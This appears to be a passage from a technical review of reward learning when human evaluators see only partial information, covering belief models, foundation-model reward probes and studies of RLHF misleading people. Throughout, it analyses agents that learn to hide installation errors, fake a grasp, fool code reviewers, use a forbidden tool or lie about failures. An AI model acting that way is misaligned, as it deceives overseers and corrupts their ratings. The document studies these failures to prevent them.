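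The human and the logs are the same as before, so the missing information must have come from the features. We used a single feature for an installed CUDA, which assumes that the human values a success equally under either command. We also assumed that doing nothing is worth exactly zero, because an agent that stops at once has no features. Both assumptions are true here. But if the human preferred successes with ordinary logging, these features could not represent that preference, and the learner would be confident in a wrong answer.

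The set V makes such assumptions more visible, because trainers can keep a separate reward for each state and say explicitly which rewards they exclude.

### Faithfulness

Besides completeness, which concerns what a learner can infer from the human's ratings, Lang and Forré define a consistency condition on the human. A belief model is **faithful** if any two admissible rewards that give every trajectory the same return also give every observation the same observation return. Two sets of values that agree about everything that could happen should lead to the same ratings.

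When every reward is admissible, the argument for Theorem 2.11 works with the two functions exchanged. The model is faithful exactly when the perceived strengths are weighted sums of true ones:

f_obs(o) = Σ c(o, ξ) · f(ξ), summed over trajectories ξ

Multiplying by R shows that the observation return of o is the sum of c(o, ξ) · G(ξ). This is the formula for trajectory beliefs with c(o, ξ) in place of b(ξ|o), the probability that the human gives to ξ. Lang and Forré note that the weights c(o, ξ) need not be probabilities.

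For example, suppose an agent can write only two working programs, one secure and one vulnerable. The features are "working" and "vulnerable", with true strengths of (1, 0) for the secure program and (1, 1) for the vulnerable one. A reviewer who perceives (1, 0.3) gives the secure program a weight of 0.7 and the vulnerable one 0.3, and these weights could be probabilities. An alarmed reviewer might perceive the vulnerability at 1.5 times its true strength, or (1, 1.5), which gives weights of −0.5 and 1.5. A reviewer who sees no vulnerability but thinks the program only half works perceives (0.5, 0), which gives weights of 0.5 and 0 that don't sum to one. All three reviewers are faithful, but only the first one's ratings could come from a belief about which program the agent wrote.

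Trajectory beliefs are always faithful because the weights are the beliefs themselves, but feature beliefs can be unfaithful when the human perceives something that never happens. Suppose neither program is ever slow, but the reviewer thinks the secure program is slow after reading one summary of it and not after reading another. Changing the reward for slowness doesn't change either program's return, but it changes the reviewer's rating after the first summary.

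This inconsistency doesn't harm the learner. If the reviewer values slowness at −2 and working code at 5, their ratings are 3 after the first summary and 5 after the second. The learner finds the value of working code from the second rating. If the reviewer also recognises the vulnerability in the other program, the learner can recover every return. It also learns the reward for slowness, though the agent will never need it. Lang and Forré don't require faithfulness, and the proofs of Proposition 2.7 and Theorem 2.11 don't use it.

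### The linearity assumption

The model assumes that the human's return and observation return are both linear in the features. This is restrictive because the value of one feature often depends on another. For example, a vulnerability that lowers the return by 10 in a working program may be harmless in a program that doesn't run.

Trainers can deal with this by adding a feature for the combination "works and is vulnerable". But they then need to know how strongly the human perceives the combination, and they can't work this out from the perceived strengths of its parts. A reviewer who gives each property a probability of 0.5 could give the combination any probability from 0 to 0.5, depending on how often they expect vulnerable programs to work, so the combination could lower their rating by anything from 0 to 5 points. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,023 possible combinations, and a model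 that included all of them would be nearly as hard to specify as a belief over trajectories.

Even when the human perceives every feature correctly, ratings can also mislead a learner if the human gives marks for things that are only useful as a means. Suppose the reviewer adds 2 points for a test suite only because tests make bugs less likely. A linear model fits this by giving tests a reward of 2. An agent could then earn 10 points for a program that doesn't work but has five test suites, and only 6 for a working, readable program without tests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a simple decision process, that even slightly mixing means and ends in the human's feedback can lead to severe misalignment.

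### Ratings that the trainers know exactly

The calculations above use the exact observation return of each o. Real ratings contain noise, and its effect depends on the perceived strengths. In the story example, if each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the inferred rewards have standard deviations of 0.67 for humour and 0.88 for each of the other three features. Ratings can also be limited by the ends of the scale. If the review form doesn't allow marks below 0, the reviewer gives program 4 a 0 instead of a −4, and the learner infers a reward of −6 for a vulnerability.

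Comparisons contain less information than ratings, because they determine the observation returns only up to a constant. Suppose the story evaluator only compares A, B, C and D with each other. The reward (−1, 4, 2, 0) gives the stories 6, 3, 4 and 1. Each is 3 higher than the true rating, so the comparisons come out the same. But a violent story with a lesson is worth 1 instead of −1, so a learner with this reward would prefer it to a story with none of the four features.

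The trainers can fix this by including such a plain story in the comparisons. Its observation return is 0 under any reward, so comparing the others with it gives their exact ratings. This doesn't work in the CUDA task, because the human suspects a hidden failure even when the log is empty. Comparisons of the five logs also fit rewards of 1 for the driver, 12 for CUDA, −3 for a failure and +3 for concealing one. These rewards make a concealed failure better than a visible one, so the agent again learns to suppress errors.

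Lang and Forré discuss choices in an appendix, for belief models they call balanced. The unknown constant is harmless if every change to the reward that raises all observation returns equally also raises all trajectory returns equally. The story model without the plain story and the CUDA model with four features both fail this requirement.

### Knowing the features and the beliefs

The learner also needs to know f and f_obs exactly. A wrong f_obs distorts the inferred rewards in the same way as a wrong estimate of trust in the NumPy task. If the reviewer perceives the flaw in program 4 at a strength of 0.2 but the learner assumes 1, the learner infers that a vulnerability is worth −2 instead of −10, and wrongly ranks a working but vulnerable program above a secure and readable one that doesn't work.

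Knowing f is difficult for a different reason. To use the corrected reward on program 3, the trainers need a way to detect a vulnerability that the reviewer missed. Even then, they need the reviewer's ratings to learn how bad a vulnerability is compared with code that doesn't work. For flaws that no human can find, Lang and Forré propose getting the feature strengths from the internal representations of large pretrained models.

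## Using a substitute when the human's belief model is unknown

Learning from feature beliefs requires the human's feature set F, the true strengths f and the perceived strengths f_obs, and trainers will rarely know any of these exactly. Lang and Forré therefore ask when trainers could use a substitute belief model. We mark the parts of the substitute with hats: features F̂, true strengths f̂, perceived strengths f̂_obs and admissible rewards V̂. The map Γ̂ turns its rewards into returns, and Γ̂_obs turns them into observation returns.

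The substitute **covers** the human's belief model if, for every reward R that the human might have, there is a reward R̂ in V̂ with

Γ̂(R̂) = Γ(R) and Γ̂_obs(R̂) = Γ_obs(R)

R̂ gives every trajectory the value it has for the human and predicts how the human would rate every observation. R̂ may look nothing like R, and F̂ may contain thousands of features that the human has never thought about.

Ordinary RLHF fails this test because it uses a single R̂ for both the true return and the human's rating. A naive learner treats the rating as a judgment of the full trajectory, so its perceived strengths always equal its true ones. For the robot hand in front of the ball, R̂ can give the true return of 0 or the rating of 8, but not both. Ordinary RLHF therefore covers only a human whose ratings always match the true returns.

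Lang and Forré's Theorem 3.2 is the main reason to want covering. It states that if the substitute covers the human's belief model and is complete, any R̂ in V̂ that reproduces the human's ratings gives the true return of every trajectory.

For the proof, let R be the human's real reward. Covering provides some R̂₀ in V̂ that reproduces both the true returns and the ratings. The trainers may have found a different reward R̂ that reproduces the ratings. The difference R̂ − R̂₀ then changes no rating, so it lies in the kernel of Γ̂_obs. Completeness means that such a difference changes no return either. Hence Γ̂(R̂) = Γ̂(R̂₀) = G. ∎

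The trainers never need to find R̂₀, or to learn what the human's features are. They only need to fit the ratings.

### The price of a flexible substitute

A substitute that covers the human's belief model has all of that model's ambiguity. If some change to R alters the returns but none of the ratings, covering guarantees that some change in V̂ does the same. So a covering model can be complete only if the human's own model is complete, and no substitute can recover information that the ratings do not contain.

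The substitute can also add ambiguity. If the human in the CUDA task values only the four features used earlier (the driver, CUDA, a failure and its concealment), the ratings determine every return. A substitute with a separate reward for each of the seven states covers this model, because it can give both kinds of success the same reward and give a hidden failure the sum of the rewards for failing and concealing. But V̂ then also contains rewards that this human could never have, such as a bonus for successes with suppressed errors. The ratings can't rule them all out, so the ambiguity grows from zero directions to two.

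Using the four features instead of the seven states leaves no ambiguity, but the features don't cover a human who cares which command produced a success, so the theorem no longer applies. Lang and Forré discuss this trade-off between coverage and ambiguity. Trainers who know little about the human want a large V̂, but every reward they add to it is one more that the ratings may fail to exclude.

### Translating one set of features into another

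Because V is a linear space, the covering condition only needs to be checked for the rewards in a basis of V. Lang and Forré show that covering is equivalent to the existence of a **morphism**, a linear map Φ from V to V̂ such that R and Φ(R) always produce the same returns and the same observation returns. If a morphism exists, covering holds with R̂ = Φ(R). Conversely, if covering holds, each reward in a basis of V has a matching reward in V̂. The basis might consist of three rewards, which give one point for working code, for readable code and for a vulnerability respectively. Every other R is a weighted sum of the basis rewards, and Φ can map it to the same weighted sum of their matches. Both kinds of return still agree because Γ, Γ_obs and their counterparts are all linear.

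This still refers to rewards, which the trainers don't know. Theorem 3.5 gives a sufficient condition in terms of features. Suppose a linear map Ψ translates the substitute's feature strengths into the human's:

f(ξ) = Ψ f̂(ξ) for every trajectory, and f_obs(o) = Ψ f̂_obs(o) for every observation

Then the substitute covers the human's belief model, provided that V̂ contains the rewards defined below. The proof takes one line:

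f(ξ) · R = (Ψ f̂(ξ)) · R = f̂(ξ) · (Ψᵀ R)

Ψᵀ is the transpose of Ψ, and Ψᵀ R is the reward that V̂ has to contain. The same line with f_obs and f̂_obs gives the observation returns. Ψ translates features from the substitute to the human, and Ψᵀ translates rewards from the human to the substitute.

The theorem only requires that Ψ exists, so nobody has to know what it is. But the same Ψ has to appear in both equations, recovering the human's beliefs from f̂_obs and the true features from f̂.

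### A hand, a button and a symmetry

Lang and Forré illustrate covering with a robot hand and a button on a grid, and a human who is indifferent to how the scene is oriented. In a small version of this example, the button is in the middle of a 3 × 3 grid, and only the hand's final square matters. The human assigns a value of 10 if the hand is on the button, 4 if it is on any square directly beside the button, and 1 if it is in any corner. An obstacle hides the middle square and the one to its right. If the hand disappears behind the obstacle, the human thinks it is equally likely to be in either hidden square, so they give a rating of 7.

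We can describe this human with three belief models.

| Belief model | Features | Admissible rewards | Ambiguous directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's own | On the button, beside it, in a corner | Any | 0 |
| Squares with general rewards | The nine squares | Any | 1 |
| Squares with symmetric rewards | The nine squares | Equal for all four sides and equal for all four corners | 0 |

Both models with nine squares cover the human's model. The translation Ψ adds up the strengths of the four side squares to get "beside the button", and does the same for the corners. Its transpose copies the human's reward for "beside" to all four side squares. The resulting reward is always symmetric, so the model still covers the human's when V̂ is restricted to symmetric rewards.

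Restricting the learner to symmetric rewards removes the ambiguity. With general rewards, the learner can infer from the rating of 7 only that the two hidden squares are worth 7 on average. The button could be worth 10 and the hidden side square 4, or the button 4 and the side square 10. With the second set of values, the agent would park the hand beside the button, where nobody can see it. A naive learner would give both squares a 7, so its agent would have no reason to press the button. With symmetric rewards, the learner can infer from the three visible side squares that the hidden one is worth 4, and solving (x + 4)/2 = 7 gives x = 10 for the button.

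The substitute doesn't have to match the human's belief in every detail. This human may have thought "beside the button" without picturing which side. The model with symmetric rewards could assign that half of the belief to the left square, which is in plain view, and still recover the right returns.

If the symmetry is false, however, the learner can't detect this from the ratings. Suppose that a hand to the right of the button blocks an emergency switch, so the human values that square at −8. The rating for a hidden hand falls to 1. The symmetric model still fits all the ratings, but it now gives the button a value of −2. The agent therefore stops beside the button instead, and may well choose the side with the switch.

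### A foundation model as the substitute

For realistic tasks, nobody can write out the features as a list of squares. Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, such as a language model. When such a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. If the properties that people care about correspond to weighted sums of these numbers, a linear translation exists for the true strengths.

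1. Run the model on the full trajectory ξ and take the activations at some layer as f̂(ξ).
2. Adapt the model so that its activations on the observation o reflect what the human would think had happened. These are f̂_obs(o).
3. Fit a reward probe R̂, with one weight per activation, so that f̂_obs(o) · R̂ matches the human's feedback.
4. Score full trajectories with f̂(ξ) · R̂ and train the agent on these scores.

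The trainers can do the adaptation in several ways. They can give the same model only the observation, or add a belief prompt, which asks the model to consider what a particular evaluator would conclude. They can also use an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training finished, in the hope that its mistakes are closer to the human's.

By far the easiest substitute is to fit the reward model to only what the human saw and later run it on the full record. For example, a ChatGPT user might rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it. The trainers would fit the reward model using only the answer, then give it both the answer and the pages when it scores new behaviour. A naive learner would include the pages in both steps.

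In the CUDA task, this works if the model fills in the gaps in the log as the human does. Suppose its activations encode the four features, and on a driver-only log they encode a hidden failure at strength ĥ. The human has a suspicion of 1/3 and, with r = 1, rates the log at −1. The other logs give the driver a value of 1 and a failure a value of −5, so the inferred value x of concealment satisfies

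1 + ĥ · (−5 + x) = −1, which gives x = 5 − 2/ĥ

With ĥ = 1/3, x is −1, which is correct. With ĥ = 1/2, x is +1, so a hidden failure scores higher than a visible one and the agent learns to suppress errors. This happens whenever ĥ is above 0.4. The empty log leads to the same equation, so the fit is perfect and the trainers see no sign of a problem. Too little suspicion does no harm here, because it only makes the learner exaggerate how much the human minds concealment, and the best policy still conceals nothing.

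The easy version has a larger problem when the human sees everything but lacks the skill to judge it. The code reviewer valued a vulnerability at −10, but missed an obscure one in program 3 and rated that program 6. The reviewer did notice the plain-text password in program 4 and rated that program −4. A capable model reading the same programs may detect both flaws. It then has two working, readable, vulnerable programs rated 6 and −4, and a least-squares fit estimates the value of a vulnerability at −5. If the reviewer noticed only one vulnerability in ten, the estimate would be −1. Withholding information from the model can't reproduce the reviewer's mistake, because the reviewer saw both programs in full.

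A belief prompt or an earlier checkpoint might reproduce the human's belief model. But training can change what each activation encodes, so a reward probe fitted to the earlier checkpoint's activations may be inaccurate on the current model's. In the terms of Theorem 3.5, there would then be no single Ψ for both.

### Whether activations can carry a human's mistakes

Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary, and no published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure. However, research on how language models represent people's beliefs is growing.

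Much of this research uses false-belief stories, in which a character misses an event and so forms a false belief about the situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave such stories to two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations) on the models' attention heads. The probes could decode both what the character believed and what was actually true. According to *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), pushing the activations along the directions found by such probes significantly changes how models answer questions about beliefs, so the models do use this information. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) finds that probes can also decode a character's belief from the activations of a model that watches video, which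 is closer to the robot-hand case.

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used control tasks to check that their probes weren't picking up spurious correlations. They found that larger models and fine-tuned models represent others' beliefs substantially better.

These results suggest that the information is present, but they don't establish that the human's mistaken belief appears where the model would otherwise encode the truth, as Theorem 3.5 requires. They may even be evidence against the belief prompt, because the probes found the character's belief and the truth separately.

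Suppose that one weighted sum of activations, t, encodes whether the ball is grasped, and another, e, encodes whether the evaluator thinks it is. For a clear video of a real grasp, both are 1 and the rating is 10. In a second video, the hand is in front of the ball without grasping it, and the evaluator is 80% sure of a grasp. A prompted model that represents the two separately has t = 0 and e = 0.8, and the rating is 8. The only weights that fit both ratings are 0 for t and 10 for e. The reward probe therefore rewards the evaluator's impression, and an agent trained on it would keep fooling the evaluator. If the model doesn't compute e when it reads full trajectories without the prompt, even a real grasp gets a reward of 0.

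Trainers could avoid this problem by reading e when they fit the reward and t when they apply it. They would need a matched pair of probes for every feature, with labelled examples to train each probe. They would therefore have to know in advance which features matter to the human, which the foundation model was meant to make unnecessary.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how the separation arises, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One group of attention heads in the middle layers tracks whether a representation diverges from the current state of the world, and a different group in later layers retrieves the answer. The same pattern appears when the outdated representation is a photograph instead of a person's belief. This may help with an incomplete log, since a log is also a record that can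 differ from the facts. It is less clear that a general mechanism for spotting divergence would help with a mathematician who has read every line of a proof and missed the gap.

The representations of other people's beliefs are also fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in the experiment with Mistral and DeepSeek, the representation of the true state stayed fairly stable, but the representation of the character's belief shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt. If rewording a belief prompt moved ĥ from 0.35 to 0.45 in the CUDA example, the agent would start hiding errors.

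*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested the outputs of 41 open-weight models and found that only 34% were sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge. Larger models did better, but none fully accounted for the effect in people. Like people, the models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after an indirect cue such as where John looks. Evidence from outputs is weaker than the probing results because a model can produce the right answer about someone's mistake without its activations having the form the proposal needs.

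### Making the model adopt the mistake

Fine-tuning might make a model act on a false belief when a prompt can't. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a short research note, compares the two methods using statements of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". After fine-tuning on synthetic documents that made this claim, the model acted to a moderate extent as though X were true, but much less so when the belief would harm the user. When the claim appeared only in the prompt, the model didn't act on X. The experiment concerned a model's beliefs about itself, so it bears only indirectly on evaluators, but it suggests that a prompt may teach the model about a mistake without changing what it treats as true.

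Trainers may not need to state the evaluator's beliefs. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that this training affected models from three families, on measures as varied as stated confidence and the share a model claims in a negotiation. If the same holds for reviewers' reactions, trainers could fine-tune a model on reviewers' written comments about past programs, in the hope that it picks up the reviewers' blind spots.

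Checking whether this had worked would be difficult. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have no crisp beliefs that one could look up, only a collection of tendencies that resemble beliefs. A model might repeat a reviewer's opinion that a program is safe while its activations still represent the flaw. The reward probe would then go wrong in the same way it did with t and e.

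Theorem 3.5 needs a linear translation, and partial beliefs may not meet that requirement. A suspicion of 1/3 has to be encoded a third of the way between no suspicion and certainty, at least in the part of the encoding that affects the reward probe's output. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes an experiment in which Llama 3.2 1B received long sequences of random integers. As the integers' distribution changed, the activations encoding the model's estimate of it moved along a curve instead of a straight line.

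A gentle curve may cause only small errors. If beliefs from 0 to 1 were spaced evenly along a quarter circle, a linear probe that was exact at 0, 0.5 and 1 would output 0.23 for a belief of 0.25. A curve that doubled back would be worse, because any linear probe would give the same value to some pairs of different beliefs.

### When a richer model offers more ways to fit

Larger models should be better at representing both the truth and the human's beliefs, but they also make the ambiguity worse. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* studies a related method in models with up to 405 billion parameters. It finds that larger models separate honest from deceptive answers more cleanly, but warns that larger reward models could also better represent a fallible labeller's blind spots.

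Suppose the adaptation is perfect, so the model's activations on program 4 encode a vulnerability and those on program 3 do not. A rich representation may also contain a feature for "a flaw this reviewer would notice", with a strength of 1 in program 4. We can then infer from the rating of −4 only that the two features together are worth −10. A reward probe trained to keep its weights small would give each of them −5. Program 3 contains a vulnerability that the reviewer would not notice, so when the probe is applied to the full program, it would give a score of 1, although the true value is −4. If the probe put all the weight on being noticed, the score would be 6, the same as the reviewer's mistaken rating.

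The trainers can try to separate the two features with more varied data. A second reviewer who has the same values but notices different flaws would help, because the vulnerability would matter equally to both reviewers even when only one of them notices it.

There are also thousands of activations, and full trajectories contain material that never appears in a log, such as the command `2> /dev/null` itself. This material may activate directions that were absent from the rated examples. A linear reward probe that starts from zero and learns by gradient descent gives these directions no weight, because each update only adds multiples of activations it was trained on. The agent is then neither rewarded nor penalised for them, which is fairly safe unless the human would have cared about them.

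### Comparisons and flaws that nobody notices

Theorem 3.2 assumes that the trainers have ratings. If they have comparisons instead, the substitute must be balanced as well as complete. The earlier proof then works with a constant added, because R̂ − R̂₀ raises every observation return by the same amount, and balance ensures that it also raises every trajectory return equally.

Training a foundation model does not ensure that its activations are balanced. Suppose a reviewer values working code at 5 and the absence of malware at 10, but never considers that a program might contain malware, and so perceives its absence at strength 1 in every program. They rate working code 15 and broken code 10, and a learner can work out both values from these ratings. If the reviewer only compares programs instead of rating them, the 10 cancels out of every comparison. A reward of −10 for the absence of malware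 then fits just as well, and an agent trained on it would prefer working malware, at 5, to a clean working program, at −5. A reward probe that started from zero would leave the value at 0 and make the agent indifferent between the two. The trainers would need at least one comparison with a program that the reviewer knows to contain malware.

A foundation model can help with flaws that no human ever notices only if its representation breaks them down into familiar parts. Suppose the activations encode an obscure vulnerability as the sum of "vulnerable" and "obscure". Reviewers have noticed plain-text passwords, which are vulnerable but not obscure, and taken off 10 points for each. They have also noticed harmless obscure tricks and taken off 1 point for each. The reward probe then scores the obscure vulnerability at −11, although nobody has knowingly rated one. In the terms of Theorem 2.11,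 the obscure vulnerability's true strengths are a weighted sum of strengths that the reviewers perceived.

This might not be what the reviewers want. Someone who thinks that few attackers would find the flaw might take off only 3 points, and a sum of separate parts can't represent that. If the model instead encodes the flaw in a direction unrelated to anything a reviewer has perceived, no amount of this kind of feedback will reveal how bad the flaw is.

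## Tests with real evaluators and ways to change what they see

Most of the evidence so far comes from algebra and simulated humans, but a few studies have had real people evaluate trained models. Their results fit the theory, although none measured a rater's belief well enough to fill in a belief matrix. Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by changing what evaluators see or how they rate.

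### Whether real people are misled

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people to shop with the help of a chatbot. Each participant saw a list of products with some details hidden and had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about that feature or the price, then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

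Half of the participants used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, as in ordinary RLHF. The other half used a version trained on feedback given after the outcome was known.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
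| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

The first rating is like an observation return, and the second is closer to a true return. On balance, people overrated the first chatbot by about 1.1 points and the second chatbot by almost nothing. A company that looked only at the first ratings would have seen hardly any difference between the two chatbots.

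A larger language model playing the customer gave the feedback used in training, so the study shows that behaviour learned from a simulated judge can mislead people too. Liang and colleagues didn't ask participants what they believed about the hidden features. We can only infer those beliefs from what people bought and how their ratings changed.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, for example, the use of vague "weasel words" rose by about 10%. Satisfaction is again only indirect evidence of belief. Newer models can also learn to cheat without human raters. When Li and colleagues rewarded three small models only for correct answers in a search task, the models' use of a forbidden tool rose from under 1%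 to nearly 100%.

The 2017 robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball was a single anecdote. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people make this kind of mistake. They used two tasks:

- **Reading questions.** A model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
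- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own tests.

The evaluators did not supply the training feedback. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they rewarded a third model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. People approved all three models' outputs more often after training, but the outputs were barely more accurate. The next table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

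| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not trying less hard. But the programs were tangled and hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests, which the wrong programs often passed. Because the evaluators could see the whole program, the feature model describes their mistakes better than a belief over unseen trajectories does.

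Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were, but warn against treating the answers as true probabilities. The payment scheme gave evaluators a reason to overstate their confidence. In the programming task, a fully confident judgment earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a 75% confident one earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and only $2 by admitting doubt. To measure beliefs, the researchers could have paid $9 multiplied by one minus the squared error of the stated probability. The same evaluator would then earn $6.75 for saying 50% and $4.50 on average for claiming certainty.

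The error rates can't replace that measurement. If 48% of evaluators accept a wrong program, all the evaluators might be close to undecided, or about half might be certain that it works while the rest have spotted the bug.

### A dispute about the training set-up

In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code behind Wen and colleagues' study and found that the models in the reading task received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, which in most cases was too little to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded convincing.

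Chandna and colleagues repeated the training run that used general chatbot comparisons. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read it all, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the passages again, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training as it had originally, so the missing text may not fully explain the original fall. They did not repeat the human study or the other two training runs, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

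Wen and colleagues replied that many developers cut long texts. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

The human results are still good evidence about what happens when a model learns to satisfy an evaluator who lacks the relevant facts, which is the situation the theory describes, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF creates that situation. The programming result is less affected because the cut removed part of the problem description in only about 30% of cases. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

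People also miss errors that no training process has optimised to fool them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so a model of their beliefs would need to account for the size of an error.

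### Rating after the consequences are known

An evaluator who rates an interaction as soon as it ends has to predict its consequences, and the agent can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues therefore show the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. In training, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and a second model (the world model) simulates what happens next.

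Let s be the hidden state of the world after the conversation, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution, and let U(s) be the value the customer will get from their decision in that state. The two kinds of feedback are then

immediate: Σ b(s|o) · U(s), summed over the possible states

after a simulated outcome: Σ P_W(s) · U(s), where P_W is the world model's probability

The chatbot's words affect the customer's belief, b(s|o), but not P_W, provided the trainers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The chatbot can still influence what the customer decides to buy, but it gains nothing by making a bad product sound good. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model is sometimes wrong, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer.

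In the shopping task, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. Training on feedback given after simulated outcomes raised both. Hindsight feedback had the same advantage in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

Hindsight would solve the NumPy task. If the human tries to import NumPy after each run, the import works after a quiet success and fails if the agent stopped after Python, so the human values every trajectory correctly regardless of their trust. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, even naive learning would then select the default installation.

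In the CUDA task, the same check does not help. A program that needs CUDA fails to run after either a hidden failure or an honest stop, so the human's suspicion stays the same, and with h = 1/3 the agent still learns to suppress errors. Hindsight helps only if the things the human cares about have different visible consequences. It also would not reveal a security vulnerability that nobody has exploited yet.

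Simulated outcomes also have to depend on what really happened. In the shopping task, a table of every product's features provides that information. If the world model in the NumPy task had no record of whether the agent had installed anything, and simulated a working import with probability s after every silent log, an honest stop and a quiet success would both be worth about 1 + 5s on average. The trainers would have replaced the human's trust with the probability s, and naive learning would go wrong in the same ways as before.

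Running a program before anyone rates it can also provide evidence about what it does. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked weaker AI models to review the work of coding agents. When they gave the reviewers structured evidence that nobody had checked, the reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more good work. With results from the official tests, five of six reviewers improved on both measures, and two classified all 122 held-out cases correctly. Most new software has no official tests, so these results are an upper limit on what such evidence can do.

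*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) concerns AI judges that have no reference answer and can be misled by a plausible wrong answer. It proposes that a judge should work out its own answer before using the one it has to grade. A human evaluator could do the same with a reading question, but can't work out from a log whether an installation succeeded.

### Adding a few ratings from people who saw everything

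Trainers could also buy a few careful labels and add them to many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off in yes-or-no language tasks. They trained Llama-3 8B first on labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels, and assumed a correct label costs ten times as much as a weak one. The table shows the best mix for each budget, where a budget of 1 buys one correct label.

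| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A mixture of weak and correct labels works best at medium budgets, because the weak labels teach the model roughly what the task is and the correct ones then improve its accuracy. Trainers with a small budget can't afford enough correct labels to teach the model the task, while those with a large budget have no reason to buy weak ones. Larger models needed fewer correct labels.

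The weak labels in this experiment came from a small model, and human raters who share a blind spot could be harder to correct. Suppose a naive learner in the CUDA task pools ratings of hidden failures with r = 1 and h = 1/3. Raters who saw the full run give a hidden failure −5, and those who saw only the log give it −1. If a fraction m of the raters saw the full run, a least-squares fit gives −1 − 4m. When m is below 3/4, this is higher than −4, the value of a visible failure, so the agent still learns to hide errors. Training on the full-run labels last, as Mallen and Belrose did with their careful labels, could help because the log-only labels would no longer outweigh them.

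A belief-aware learner can use full-information labels much more efficiently. Even with the right belief matrix, the CUDA task left two ambiguous directions. The human could resolve both by rating two kinds of fully shown run: a hidden failure and a successful installation with errors suppressed. From the first, the learner would find out how bad a hidden failure is, so it could work out the value of an honest stop from the driver-only log. From the second, it would find out whether the human cares which command produced a success.

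In a related approach to choosing data, Lang and Forré suggest fitting the reward probe only on examples where the trainers' belief model is accurate. These should include all the examples people judge correctly and some they misjudge in a predictable way. The trainers would then rely on the probe to generalise to harder cases.

### Asking the agent

The agent usually knows whether the installation failed, so the human could simply ask. But the agent then needs a reason to tell the truth. With r = 1 and h = 1/3, an agent that has hidden a failure gets a rating of −1 if it keeps quiet and −5 if it confesses and the human believes it. Suppose the trainers check one run in ten against the full record, and give an agent that they catch lying a rating of −5 minus a penalty L. The average rating for lying is

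0.9 · (−1) + 0.1 · (−5 − L) = −1.4 − 0.1L

so confessing pays only if L is more than 36.

Checks like this are impossible when nobody can tell whether the answer is true. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in a 2021 report and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while a person watches through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have information showing that the diamond is gone, and the person wants to train it to report this.

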